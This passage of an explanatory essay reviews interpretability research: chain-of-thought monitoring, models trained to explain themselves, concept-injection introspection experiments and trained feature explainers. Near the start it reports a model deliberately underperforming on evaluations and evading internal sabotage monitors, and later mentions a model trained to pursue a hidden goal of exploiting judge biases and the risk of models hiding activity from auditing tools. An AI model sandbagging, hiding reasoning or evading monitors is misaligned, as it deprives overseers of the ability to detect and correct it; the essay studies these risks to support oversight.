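Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model or a person reads the reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour, is attractive mainly because the text already exists. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Even if these tasks were as short as the prompts in Anthropic's experiments, tracing them by hand at two hours each would take 108,000 hours, or about 54 years of full-time work.

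The overview also reports problems with the method. Astra's monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write incriminating things there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

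These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. On OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, the company says it takes the trend seriously, and it calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring "has no good substitute now".

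Li's premise that chain of thought carries no guarantee is therefore stronger than when she wrote it. That is a reason to look for another method, but it does not show that self-explanation would work. A model that can keep incriminating material out of its reasoning might also be able to keep it out of an answer to a direct question. Training on faithful explanations might prevent this, but Korbak's remark suggests that OpenAI has no such method ready.

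### Models built to be interpretable

Developers could also train a model whose computation is easier to read, instead of trying to explain an opaque one. The company Guide Labs has done this with Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They object that in other methods, training never ties the explanation to the computation. For example, a classifier may show that an activation contains some information without showing that the model uses it.

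Steerling-8B has an extra module between its transformer layers and its output, which forces the model to express its final activation in terms of concepts. An ordinary model gives each possible token y a score ℓ(y) = h · W(y), where h is the final activation and W(y) is a list of numbers belonging to that token. In simplified form, the module writes h as a sum,

h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + r,

where e₁ is the direction for the first concept, c₁ is how strongly it is present, and r is everything that the named concepts do not cover. The score then splits into

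ℓ(y) = c₁(e₁ · W(y)) + c₂(e₂ · W(y)) + … + r · W(y).

Each term is one concept's exact contribution to the score. Setting c to zero for a concept removes that concept's direct influence on the output, without retraining.

The concepts need names, so Madsen and colleagues built a system that extracted more than 33,000 of them from millions of documents, and used it to label over a trillion tokens. They then trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments spanning a thousandfold range of computation, adding the module carried a small penalty that stayed constant across scales. Larger models also routed more of their predictions through the concepts and less through the remainder r.

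In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues had seen no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use. Madsen and colleagues' scaling results are evidence against that doubt, though they come from the company that makes the model, and eight billion weights is far below frontier size. The sum also explains only the last step exactly, from concepts to token, because ordinary transformer layers still compute the concepts. For 36 + 59, it could show that some number concept raised the score for "95", but probably not that one path had estimated the total while another computed the last digit.

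The practical drawback for a hospital is that the developer has to build the module in before pretraining, whereas Li's approach starts from an existing model. Developers could also combine the two approaches, since exact concept contributions would make good training answers for a model learning to explain itself.

### An advantage "by definition"

Li's argument depends most heavily on the premise that a model can explain itself better than an outsider can. She writes that introspective methods "by definition dominate extrospective ones", meaning that they are more faithful at any given scale. This follows from her definition of privileged access, which requires the model to outperform the outsider. But the definition doesn't establish that any model has such access, which still has to be tested.

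Li recognises this. She says the real question is whether models can achieve privileged access on the explanation tasks people care about, and she expects they can. Her 2026 survey with Barez and colleagues likewise lists privileged access among the field's hypotheses.

There are two structural reasons for optimism about models explaining themselves. A model has direct access to all its own computations, while an outside explainer has only what researchers pass to it, which may be just the activations. The outside explainer also has to learn to translate the target model's activations into its own, a step that a model explaining itself can skip.

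The argument from a model's access to its own internals is weaker than it looks. Claude 3.5 Haiku had direct access to everything it computed for 36 + 59 and still claimed to have carried the 1, so a model cannot necessarily report the information it has. Researchers can also give an outside explainer more than activations, including the results of experiments in which they switched off parts of the target model. A model answering a question in a chat normally has no such results about itself.

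The argument about translation has better support, but the advantage it leads to is not unique to the model being explained. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and had a language model judge how well the descriptions matched existing labels. On features left out of training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, while Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another developer, scored 70.3. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0, a difference from the target's score that is within the margin of error. On this task, Llama-3.1-8B therefore has privileged access relative to Qwen3-8B but not relative to Llama-3-8B. A company could get descriptions of the same quality by training a sibling model and leave the model it sells unchanged.

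Self-explanation also has to show an advantage on a task that matters. Feature labels, patching results and the effects of deleting words are convenient to test because researchers can generate the answers automatically. Answering the hospital's question of why this patient got this diagnosis may require combining many such facts. It would be encouraging if a model beat outsiders on each fact separately, but that would not show that it is also better at combining the facts into an answer.

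### What self-explanation cannot replace

Li wants researchers to keep their reverse-engineering tools, because they need them to train models to explain themselves and to test those explanations. She also thinks self-explanation will probably never provide a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

The training objective makes self-explanation depend on reverse-engineering. Li and colleagues use the same −log p loss as pretraining, but p is now the probability that the explainer assigns to T(M, q), the answer that an interpretability procedure T produces for a question q about the target model M. The objective rewards the explainer for reproducing that answer, whether it is the recorded result of a patching experiment or a rough, automatically generated feature label.

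If an experiment is easy enough to supply tens of thousands of training answers, an auditor with access to the model could often run it instead of asking the model. Self-explanation would be most useful where experiments are impractical or impossible, but there researchers have few answers to train on and few ways to check the result. Li's proposed solution is generalisation. A model trained on questions that are easy to test might learn to answer ones that are hard to test, and she calls this critical to the success of trained explainers of both kinds. Even imperfect generalisation could be useful, since a report that suggests which experiment to run could save an auditor days of searching.

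Reverse-engineering can also reveal mechanisms that researchers weren't looking for. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They expected the model to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Instead, they found that it chose the rhyme in advance and wrote the line towards it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

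In another case, they examined a model that other researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated judges used in its training. They expected the features for these biases to be active only when the biases were relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant.

A user might never think to ask about either of these things. She could ask an open question, such as how the model wrote the poem, but Li and colleagues trained their explainers on narrow questions with known answers. Researchers have no answer to teach for a mechanism they have not yet discovered.

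### Explanations through ordinary conversation

Li claims several benefits beyond the balance of scale and faithfulness. Experiments can test some, such as data efficiency, generality and control. Her claim about accessibility is more of an analogy. She argues that ChatGPT succeeded because a chat window made existing technology available to everyone, and that self-explanation could do the same for interpretability. A doctor could ask why the model diagnosed reflux, ask a follow-up question and tell the model to disregard something. An expert could ask the same model for details about individual neurons.

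Li admits that one could build a chat window for an outside explainer too, but objects that the two systems might disagree. If they give different reasons for the chatbot's diagnosis, users may be confused and lose trust in the chatbot, though sometimes they should. If the chatbot cites the patient's heartburn and the explainer reports that the user's suggestion decided the answer, the disagreement is the most useful thing the doctor could learn, and a single system would hide it.

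The analogy with ChatGPT also fails because people can't check a statement about a chatbot's internals the way they can often check its other replies, for instance by running the code it wrote. Models already produce fluent but false explanations, so making explanations easier to obtain helps only if developers first make them faithful.

The existing systems are also further from ordinary conversation than Li's example suggests. For two of the three kinds of question that Li and colleagues study, researchers insert a list of numbers into the explainer's input where a word would normally go, which a user can't do in a chat window. Only the third kind, which asks how the answer would change without part of the prompt, can be asked in text alone. Li and colleagues also leave the target model unchanged and train a copy to explain it, so a user who wanted both a diagnosis and an explanation would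 be dealing with two models, which Li hopes to avoid.

Li cites no user study showing that explanations are accessible, and she lists their usefulness to non-experts as an open problem. She suspects that most people don't need to know the exact neuron involved, but more abstract explanations may be less faithful. She proposes testing whether explanations help people make better decisions in fields such as medicine and law. Madsen and colleagues ran a study with human participants, but it tested only whether people could make sense of the concepts in their library.

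Research on doctors gives some reason for caution. Lindsey and colleagues mention one study in which a language model fine-tuned for diagnosis improved doctors' performance, and another in which a model outperformed doctors but giving them access to it did not help. Neither study tested self-explanations, but together they suggest that giving experts good information does not reliably improve their decisions, so the benefit to non-experts needs its own test.

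### Appeal to model developers

Interpretability researchers have mostly worked apart from the people who build models. Li also thinks self-explanation could change this, because developers could treat it as one more ability to train into a model. If it works and the training data become cheap enough, developers might make it a standard stage of fine-tuning, like training to follow instructions.

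There is some reason to think developers would pay for self-explanation. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use in its public products for misalignment, at what it calls significant computing cost, and says it needs auditing methods beyond the chain of thought. Anthropic has shown at least some interest in Li, the person behind the idea, since the 2026 survey lists Li as affiliated with both the company and MIT. None of this shows that a developer has made self-explanation a standard part of training, which Li presents only as a possibility.

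The drawbacks could put developers off. Li does not know whether training a model to explain itself would make it worse at other things. Training may also change the behaviour that the explanations describe, so developers would have to rerun the interpretability experiments to get correct answers. Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping the model being explained fixed, but a developer who wanted the same model to give the explanations could not.

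Developers might also want self-explanation for the wrong reason. A model that gives satisfying answers about its own reasoning is a better product, whether or not the answers are true. Customers will notice whether the answers are satisfying first, so developers could not rely on customer ratings to judge the training. They would have to keep scoring the explanations against experiments on the model, which would still require interpretability specialists.

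## Whether models have privileged access to themselves

Li's case for self-explanation rests on privileged access, which researchers have tested for in two main ways. Some test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. Others change something inside a model that its text does not reveal, and test whether the model can detect the change. Most of these experiments look for an existing ability instead of training one.

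### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues ran the best-known test of prediction. They recorded a target model M1's answers to many prompts and turned the records into questions about hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of M1's answer would be. They fine-tuned both M1 and a second model, M2, on these questions, then had both predict M1's behaviour on new prompts. If M1 predicts its own behaviour better than M2 does, it is probably using information that is not in the fine-tuning data, since both models were trained on the same data.

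The experiments covered GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues found this advantage only on simple tasks, and could not reproduce it on more complex tasks or ones that differed much from the training questions. GPT-4o even predicted Llama's sycophancy slightly better than Llama did. The limit to simple tasks would make sense if models predict their behaviour by silently simulating it, because a model can work out a short answer like "Fuji" before writing anything, but probably not a whole story.

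Llama 70B also had an advantage that may not involve introspection. If models are better at predicting models that resemble them, M1 will predict itself better than other models can, because no other model resembles it as closely.

Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for this effect in 21 open-weight models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Knowledge of language suits this test because researchers can measure it without asking the model anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They can then ask the model which sentence is better. If the model has privileged access, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no evidence that they do. Lindsey summarises the result as showing that models predict similar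 models better than dissimilar ones, with no further advantage in predicting themselves. Llama-3-8B's success at describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B fits this pattern.

These results are compatible. Song, Hu and Mahowald questioned models without extra training, while Binder and colleagues trained theirs, and training may produce an ability that untrained models lack. But comparing Llama 70B with GPT-4o cannot distinguish privileged access from resemblance. That would require comparing the target with a nearly identical model, such as a version from slightly earlier in its training.

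### The dispute over temperature

Comsa and Shanahan's example, in which a model correctly concluded that its temperature was low, raises a similar question. Temperature is an odd thing for a model to report because it affects only how the software picks each token from the network's output. A model could in principle detect it from the inside by comparing the words in its text with the probabilities it had given them. It could also notice that the text reads strangely, as any reader could.

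*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which Song, Lederman and colleagues tested this by asking a model for sentences in different styles. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was, and generally reported a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. Reflecting on itself gave the model no advantage over a different model that inferred the temperature from the prompt and the sentence.

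So the model was judging the style, and its report barely depended on the temperature in these trials. This is a problem even for Comsa and Shanahan's lightweight definition of introspection, which requires a causal link between the internal state and the report.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey avoided the problem of clues in the text by creating an internal state that the text does not mention. To find a direction for "bread", he gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference, v, represents what is specific to bread.

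In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model read the last part of the prompt and wrote its answer, he replaced its activations at one layer with

h(ℓ, t) + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. In control trials he asked the same question and added nothing.

An answer counted only if it was coherent, reported a thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own text.

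Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials over 50 concepts, and it never claimed to detect a thought when there was none. This was its best rate, with the concept injected about two-thirds of the way through the model at the most effective strength. The model did not detect injections that were too weak. When an injection was too strong, the concept dominated its response, and a model with "dust" injected reported seeing a speck of dust. Sometimes Opus 4.1 denied having an injected thought even though its response clearly showed the concept's influence. With "ocean" injected, it reported no thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

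The result also depends on the model and the question. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine commercial Claude models, but among the other seven, more capable models did not reliably do better. Models with only pretraining raised so many false alarms that they showed no net ability. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

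An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer is no, and Opus 4.1 did not start answering yes. This bias is a greater concern for some other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injections pushed the model towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about the injection. Godet later found above-chance detection in a task that did not involve answering yes or no, so this bias does not explain all the results.

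In another experiment, closer to something a user might ask, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind and put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If he injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often claimed it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check its earlier activations, which someone reading the conversation cannot see. The effect was strongest when he injected the concept just past the middle layer and weak two-thirds of the way through, so the model probably uses a different mechanism here than when it reports an injected thought.

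Detecting an injected concept and identifying it also seem to be separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models often detected that something had happened but could not reliably identify the concept, and tended to guess a common word. They found that part of this detection may come from the model's altered expectations. A model steered towards bread assigns a lower probability to a prompt about research trials, and can infer from this that something is wrong.

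### Labels that the input gives away

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel published a detailed criticism of this research in May 2026. It covers the injection experiments and experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations.

Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama models a series of sentences about everyday actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Each sentence had a label of 0 or 1, depending on whether the model's activation for it scored high or low along a direction the researchers had chosen in activation space. After enough examples, the models could predict the labels of new sentences. The researchers concluded that the models could monitor their own activations.

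In one version of the experiment, the chosen direction separated acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so a model could succeed just by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before they looked for a direction. The new direction was arbitrary, but the model's activations still determined every label, so a model that could read its own activations could have done the task. Accuracy fell nearly to the level of always guessing the more common label.

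In the other version, Ji-An and colleagues used the directions along which activations varied most. Here, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's token embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before any layer processes them. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model, so the words alone were enough to predict the label.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false statements, such as that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, and measured how strongly the true and false answers were each present across layers. Llama 3-70B and Gemma 3-27B then predicted which of three levels each strength fell into, and were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time. The classifiers learned from 450 examples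 and the models from 30, so the scores are not a fair comparison of how well each learns, but they do show that the names alone revealed much of the answer.

### Altered activations and altered prompts

The injection experiments don't have this flaw, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues grant that the experiments meet the requirement of privileged access. But they object that "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which of the two the model detected.

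To separate them, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt began by telling the model it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up in every response. Models could again answer only that there was or wasn't an injected thought. The table shows how often three models claimed there was one.

| Model | Nothing altered | Activations altered | Prompt altered |
|---|---|---|---|
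| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma never falsely reported an injection in the ordinary control trials, so it met the original standard for detecting injections. But it reported injected thoughts more than four times as often when only the prompt had changed. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which reproduced the Claude result more clearly, also mistook altered prompts for injections.

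A model whose prompt describes it as obsessed with sushi might reasonably report an injected thought if its only other option is to report nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The models still could not reliably tell injections from prompt changes. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection in 40.2% of the trials that had one and a manipulated prompt in 37.6%. When the prompt had been changed instead, it reported an injection in 17.3% of trials and a manipulated prompt in 27.7%. Among the trials where it reported either kind of tampering, it chose injection somewhat more often when there was one (52% against 38%), but the difference is far too small for an auditor to rely on.

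The comparison may underestimate how well the models can separate the two causes. For each model, Singh and colleagues reported the layer and strength at which it detected injections most accurately, and for Llama-3.1-70B this was layer 2 of 80. A change that early is much like a change in the words, which enter the network just before. Lindsey got his best results two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Singh and colleagues also tried later layers, but they chose among them by detection accuracy, and a model might separate the two causes better at a layer where it detects injections less accurately. They could not test the Claude models, which only Anthropic can alter.

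Singh and colleagues claim that the published successes don't require a model to have a second-order representation, but they do not conclude that models lack introspection. They think developers could probably train models to tell the two kinds of tampering apart, and that even this would not prove the model has such a representation.

### How models detect an injection

Zou, Sun and colleagues respond to this criticism in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They consider noticing an anomaly a form of introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. Their task is also harder to pass with only a vague sense that something is wrong, because the model has to identify which of ten positions in a text was altered, or answer "none". Only the first token of its answer counts.

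Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Gemma-3-12B chose the right position in 66% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 44%, compared with 10% by chance. When Zou and colleagues added random vectors of the same size instead of concept vectors, accuracy fell below chance. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models respond to any unusually large activation. Accuracy was also low when the researchers left the activations unchanged and wrote the concept's name into the text at that position.

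These conditions are favourable, though, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located most accurately in earlier trials. False alarms were also common for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly answered "none" in only 13% of unaltered trials when the labels were digits in shuffled order. The experiment doesn't explain the confusion that Singh and colleagues found, because it includes no prompt like the one about an obsession.

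Attention consists of many units called heads, and Zou and colleagues found two small groups of them with different functions. A group of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change. One or two "router" heads in a later layer mostly determine which position it reports. Zou and colleagues tested this with activation patching, combining gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. The models reported the position of the injection that supplied the router outputs in 38% to 40% of trials, and the position of the one that supplied the gate outputs in 3% to 5%.

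Macar and colleagues studied the original yes-or-no question in Gemma-3-27B and traced a mechanism in its MLPs. One set of features makes the model answer "No" by default. A very large number of other features each respond to particular kinds of injected concept, and together they suppress the "No" features. When Macar and colleagues restored the "No" features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a concept, its success at naming the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, which is more evidence that detecting and naming are largely separate.

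They found no single attention head that mattered, which seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' results. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict. To name one of ten positions, a model has to use attention to move information from that position to the end of the prompt.

Both mechanisms are more specific than a general bias towards "yes". But features that respond to unfamiliar activity and switch off a default answer could produce correct reports without representing that someone altered an activation. An unusual prompt might trigger the same features, and neither study tested this.

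Macar and colleagues also found when the ability appears in training, using published versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model claimed injected thoughts more often in control trials than in real ones. After preference training, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by about 10 percentage points. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, and none had to be about introspection.

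### Which internal states a model can report

Even under the best conditions, models detect some concepts far more easily than others. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B noticed "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported random directions in only nine of 100 trials, even when he injected them at about four times the usual strength.

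The size of the change explains little of this. When Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with ones they located badly, the main changes that reached the gate heads were only 4% to 22% larger for the well-located concepts. The two groups differed more in how well the change lined up with what the heads respond to. A model can therefore contain a large change that its reporting mechanism barely registers.

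*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) examines which representations a model can put into words. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human mind, in which only some of the brain's information reaches a shared workspace where many processes, including speech, can use it. If language models work similarly, much of their computation may never take a form that they can report.

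If models cannot put some of their internals into words, that would matter a great deal for interpretability. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it makes a rough estimate that the sum is near 92, but it describes carrying the 1 instead. An inability to put the estimate into words would explain this, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. Injection experiments use directions that already have names, because researchers derive them from prompts about particular words. An auditor would also want to know about circuits and attention heads, for which there may be no word. Singh and colleagues tested arbitrary directions, which are closer to this case, and the models mostly failed.

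### Changing an activation on purpose

Models might be able to control their internal states as well as report them. Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The direction for aquariums was more active than when he told them not to think about aquariums. But the prompt mentions aquariums, so anyone who reads it can tell which direction the model is supposed to activate.

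Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues designed a stricter test in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, adapted from experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score without knowing what it measures. They told a model to write the same sentence in every reply and to get as high a score as possible. The score came from a classifier that used the model's activations to estimate, for example, how positive the sentence was. They rewarded activations classified as positive in some runs and negative in others, and gave random scores in the rest. Because the text never changed, an outside reader could not work out what the score measured.

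If a model can control its activations, they should be more positive after 50 rounds in which more positive activations earned a higher score. This effect was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, which covered four Llama and Qwen models, three datasets, five layers and two ways of measuring the result. All the effects were small. The sentiment dataset accounted for 24 of the 45, and the dataset of true and false statements accounted for eight.

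The scores themselves, rather than any control by the model, may explain the sentiment result. A high score is good news, and a conversation full of good news could make the model's activations more positive. When Aoki and colleagues rewarded positive activations, sentences that already looked positive received high scores, which could have made the activations even more positive.

This is mildly reassuring for auditors, because a model that could adjust its activations at will might hide things from tools that read them. But Aoki and colleagues point out that failing this test does not show that a model lacks the ability, and they tested no model larger than Llama-3.1-70B.

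### From existing abilities to trained ones

Only Binder and colleagues had trained their models to examine themselves. The other models' weak results are therefore little evidence of what training could achieve, and there are signs that it could achieve a lot. Macar and colleagues used 8,000 examples of correct reports to train a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer of Gemma-3-27B. This raised the detection rate on 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. They also describe a study by Rivera and Africa, who trained a LoRA adapter that let a model detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, none of which had appeared in its training.

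Macar and colleagues mention an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which adding accurate information about how introspection works to the prompt raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9%. It seems that the model already has some of the ability but that something prevents it from using it.

Refusal training, which developers want to keep, may partly limit models' ability to detect injections. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma-3-27B refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. Rivera and Africa found that training a model to detect injections made it worse at refusing. A developer who trains a model to report on itself would have to check whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

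Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their experiments because fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. Such a mechanism would be enough for an auditor who needs only that task, but it would undermine Li's hope that training on easy questions will carry over to hard ones. Singh and colleagues also attribute the advantage of trained self-explainers to skipping the translation that an outsider needs, and do not count it as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. Li's approach requires only that the advantage exist, whatever its source.

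Training also worsens the problem of clues in the input. A model in training will use anything that predicts the right answer, and tens of thousands of examples give it far more chances to find such clues than the 30 that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used. Anyone who trains a model to explain itself should therefore train two comparisons: a simple classifier that sees only the input, and a rival model nearly identical to the target. They would also need cases where a change to the prompt and a change to the activations call for different answers, because most of the models that Singh and colleagues tested could appear introspective until they were tested on such cases.

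## Training a model to describe its features and computations

Li and colleagues published the central experiment for Li's proposal in November 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They trained a copy of a target model to answer three kinds of question about the target: what a feature stands for, how patching an activation would change the output, and how removing part of the prompt would change the answer. They also trained other models to answer the same questions about the target and compared the scores.

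The explainers all learn from the loss described earlier, in which an interpretability procedure T supplies the correct answer to a question q about the target M. In full, the loss is

L = −E_q [ log p( T(M, q) | q ) ],

where E_q is the average over questions and p is the probability that the explainer assigns to the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is "city names". If the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4 and the penalty is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. Nothing in the formula requires the explainer to be related to the target, so the same questions and answers can train any model.

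### Putting an activation into a prompt

A feature is a list of numbers, so researchers can't type it into a question. Li and colleagues instead use a method from *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) that involves no training. The prompt contains a meaningless placeholder and a request to summarise the message. As the model processes it, the researchers replace the placeholder's activation in an early layer with the activation they want to read. The model then continues as though the placeholder had been a piece of text.

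The model often keeps writing after it has run out of information. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained all of that or only the mountain's name. Chen and colleagues therefore score each word t_i in the description by how much the inserted activation h raises its probability:

r_i = p(t_i | prompt, earlier words, h) − p(t_i | prompt, earlier words).

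A word that follows from the earlier words alone scores near zero. In a test of the method, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was given short passages from text-based games and asked which of two states an object was in, using only the activation at the object's last mention. The model was right 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

*Patchscopes* (2024) generalises this. A researcher takes an activation from a chosen prompt, model, layer and position, and inserts it into a second prompt at a chosen layer and position, in the same model or a different one. Several older techniques are special cases of this method.

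The weakness of the untrained method is that the description depends on the size of the inserted vector. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature in Llama-3.3-70B that responds to code for handling events, such as a mouse click. At the smallest of three sizes, the model described the feature as "a small hill or mound of earth". At twice that size, it described a device that detects events, and at three times that size, a formal meeting. All three descriptions are fluent, and a user who didn't already know what the feature responds to would have no reason to prefer the second.

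### Describing features

For feature descriptions, Li and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the target and took their labels from Neuronpedia, a public library of automatically labelled features. They gave the explainer a question such as "What does … mean at layer 12?", with the feature's vector in place of the missing word. They tested it on 50 held-out features per layer, 1,550 in all, and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge how closely each description matched the feature's Neuronpedia label.

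The researchers also tested the explainers on ordinary activations from web text, which are harder to describe because each one usually mixes many features. These activations have no labels, so they scored each description by its simulator correlation, the measure described earlier for choosing feature labels. Both scores in the table are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with feature labels | Score on ordinary activations |
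|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B (SelfIE, best of five sizes) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour baseline, a comparison with the most similar training feature, tests whether the explainer only memorises. Llama-3.1-8B scores almost 18 points above this baseline, so it has learned something that carries over to new features. It also scores 36 points above the untrained model.

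The results on ordinary activations are less impressive. The untrained model already scores 43.3, and training adds about six points. The real gain is probably larger, because the untrained model had five attempts at each description, but the model had most of the ability before training. Qwen3-8B, which learned from the same labels, scores lower on ordinary activations than a baseline that copies the label of the most similar feature. It apparently learned to describe this kind of feature without learning to read Llama's activations in general.

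Li and colleagues also claim that self-explanation needs far less data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B and 55% for the nearest-neighbour baseline. On ordinary activations, the figures were 89%, 46% and 55%. Llama's 71% is a score of about 54, close to the 58.5 that the nearest-neighbour baseline gets with all the data, so they estimate that self-explanation is about a hundred times as data-efficient as that baseline.

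This would save a lot of money where labels are expensive, but some of the apparent efficiency comes from how well the model scored before training. On ordinary activations, 89% of the final score is about 44, hardly better than the untrained model's 43.3. Qwen3-8B also had to learn from the same few examples how to translate Llama's activations into its own. Li and colleagues ran this comparison only with Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show whether Llama-3-8B would have learned just as quickly.

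### When the label is wrong

A correct description can score badly if the label it is compared with is vague or wrong. Li and colleagues manually checked 100 descriptions that GPT-4.1-mini had given a score of zero. They attributed about 27% of the zeros to the explainer, about 43% to a vague or wrong label, 11% to a mistake by the judge, and 18% to features that were active too rarely to say much about. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but its existing label mentions "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes".

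So the explainer is better than a score of 76.2 suggests, at least on the cases it appeared to get completely wrong. Some scores may also be too high, because a description that reproduces a bad label gets full marks. The researchers did not check the high scores in the same way.

The simulator avoids this problem because it compares a description with the feature's real activity rather than with the label. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions score 45.1 and the labels score 43.3, so an explainer can be slightly better than the labels it learned from. If the errors in the labels are fairly random, an explainer that has learned the general pattern will not repeat them, just as a line fitted through scattered points can be closer to the truth than most of the points.

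If the labelling method systematically misses a certain kind of feature, such as one that matters only for its effect on later layers, the explainer will learn to miss it too.

### Predicting the effect of a patch

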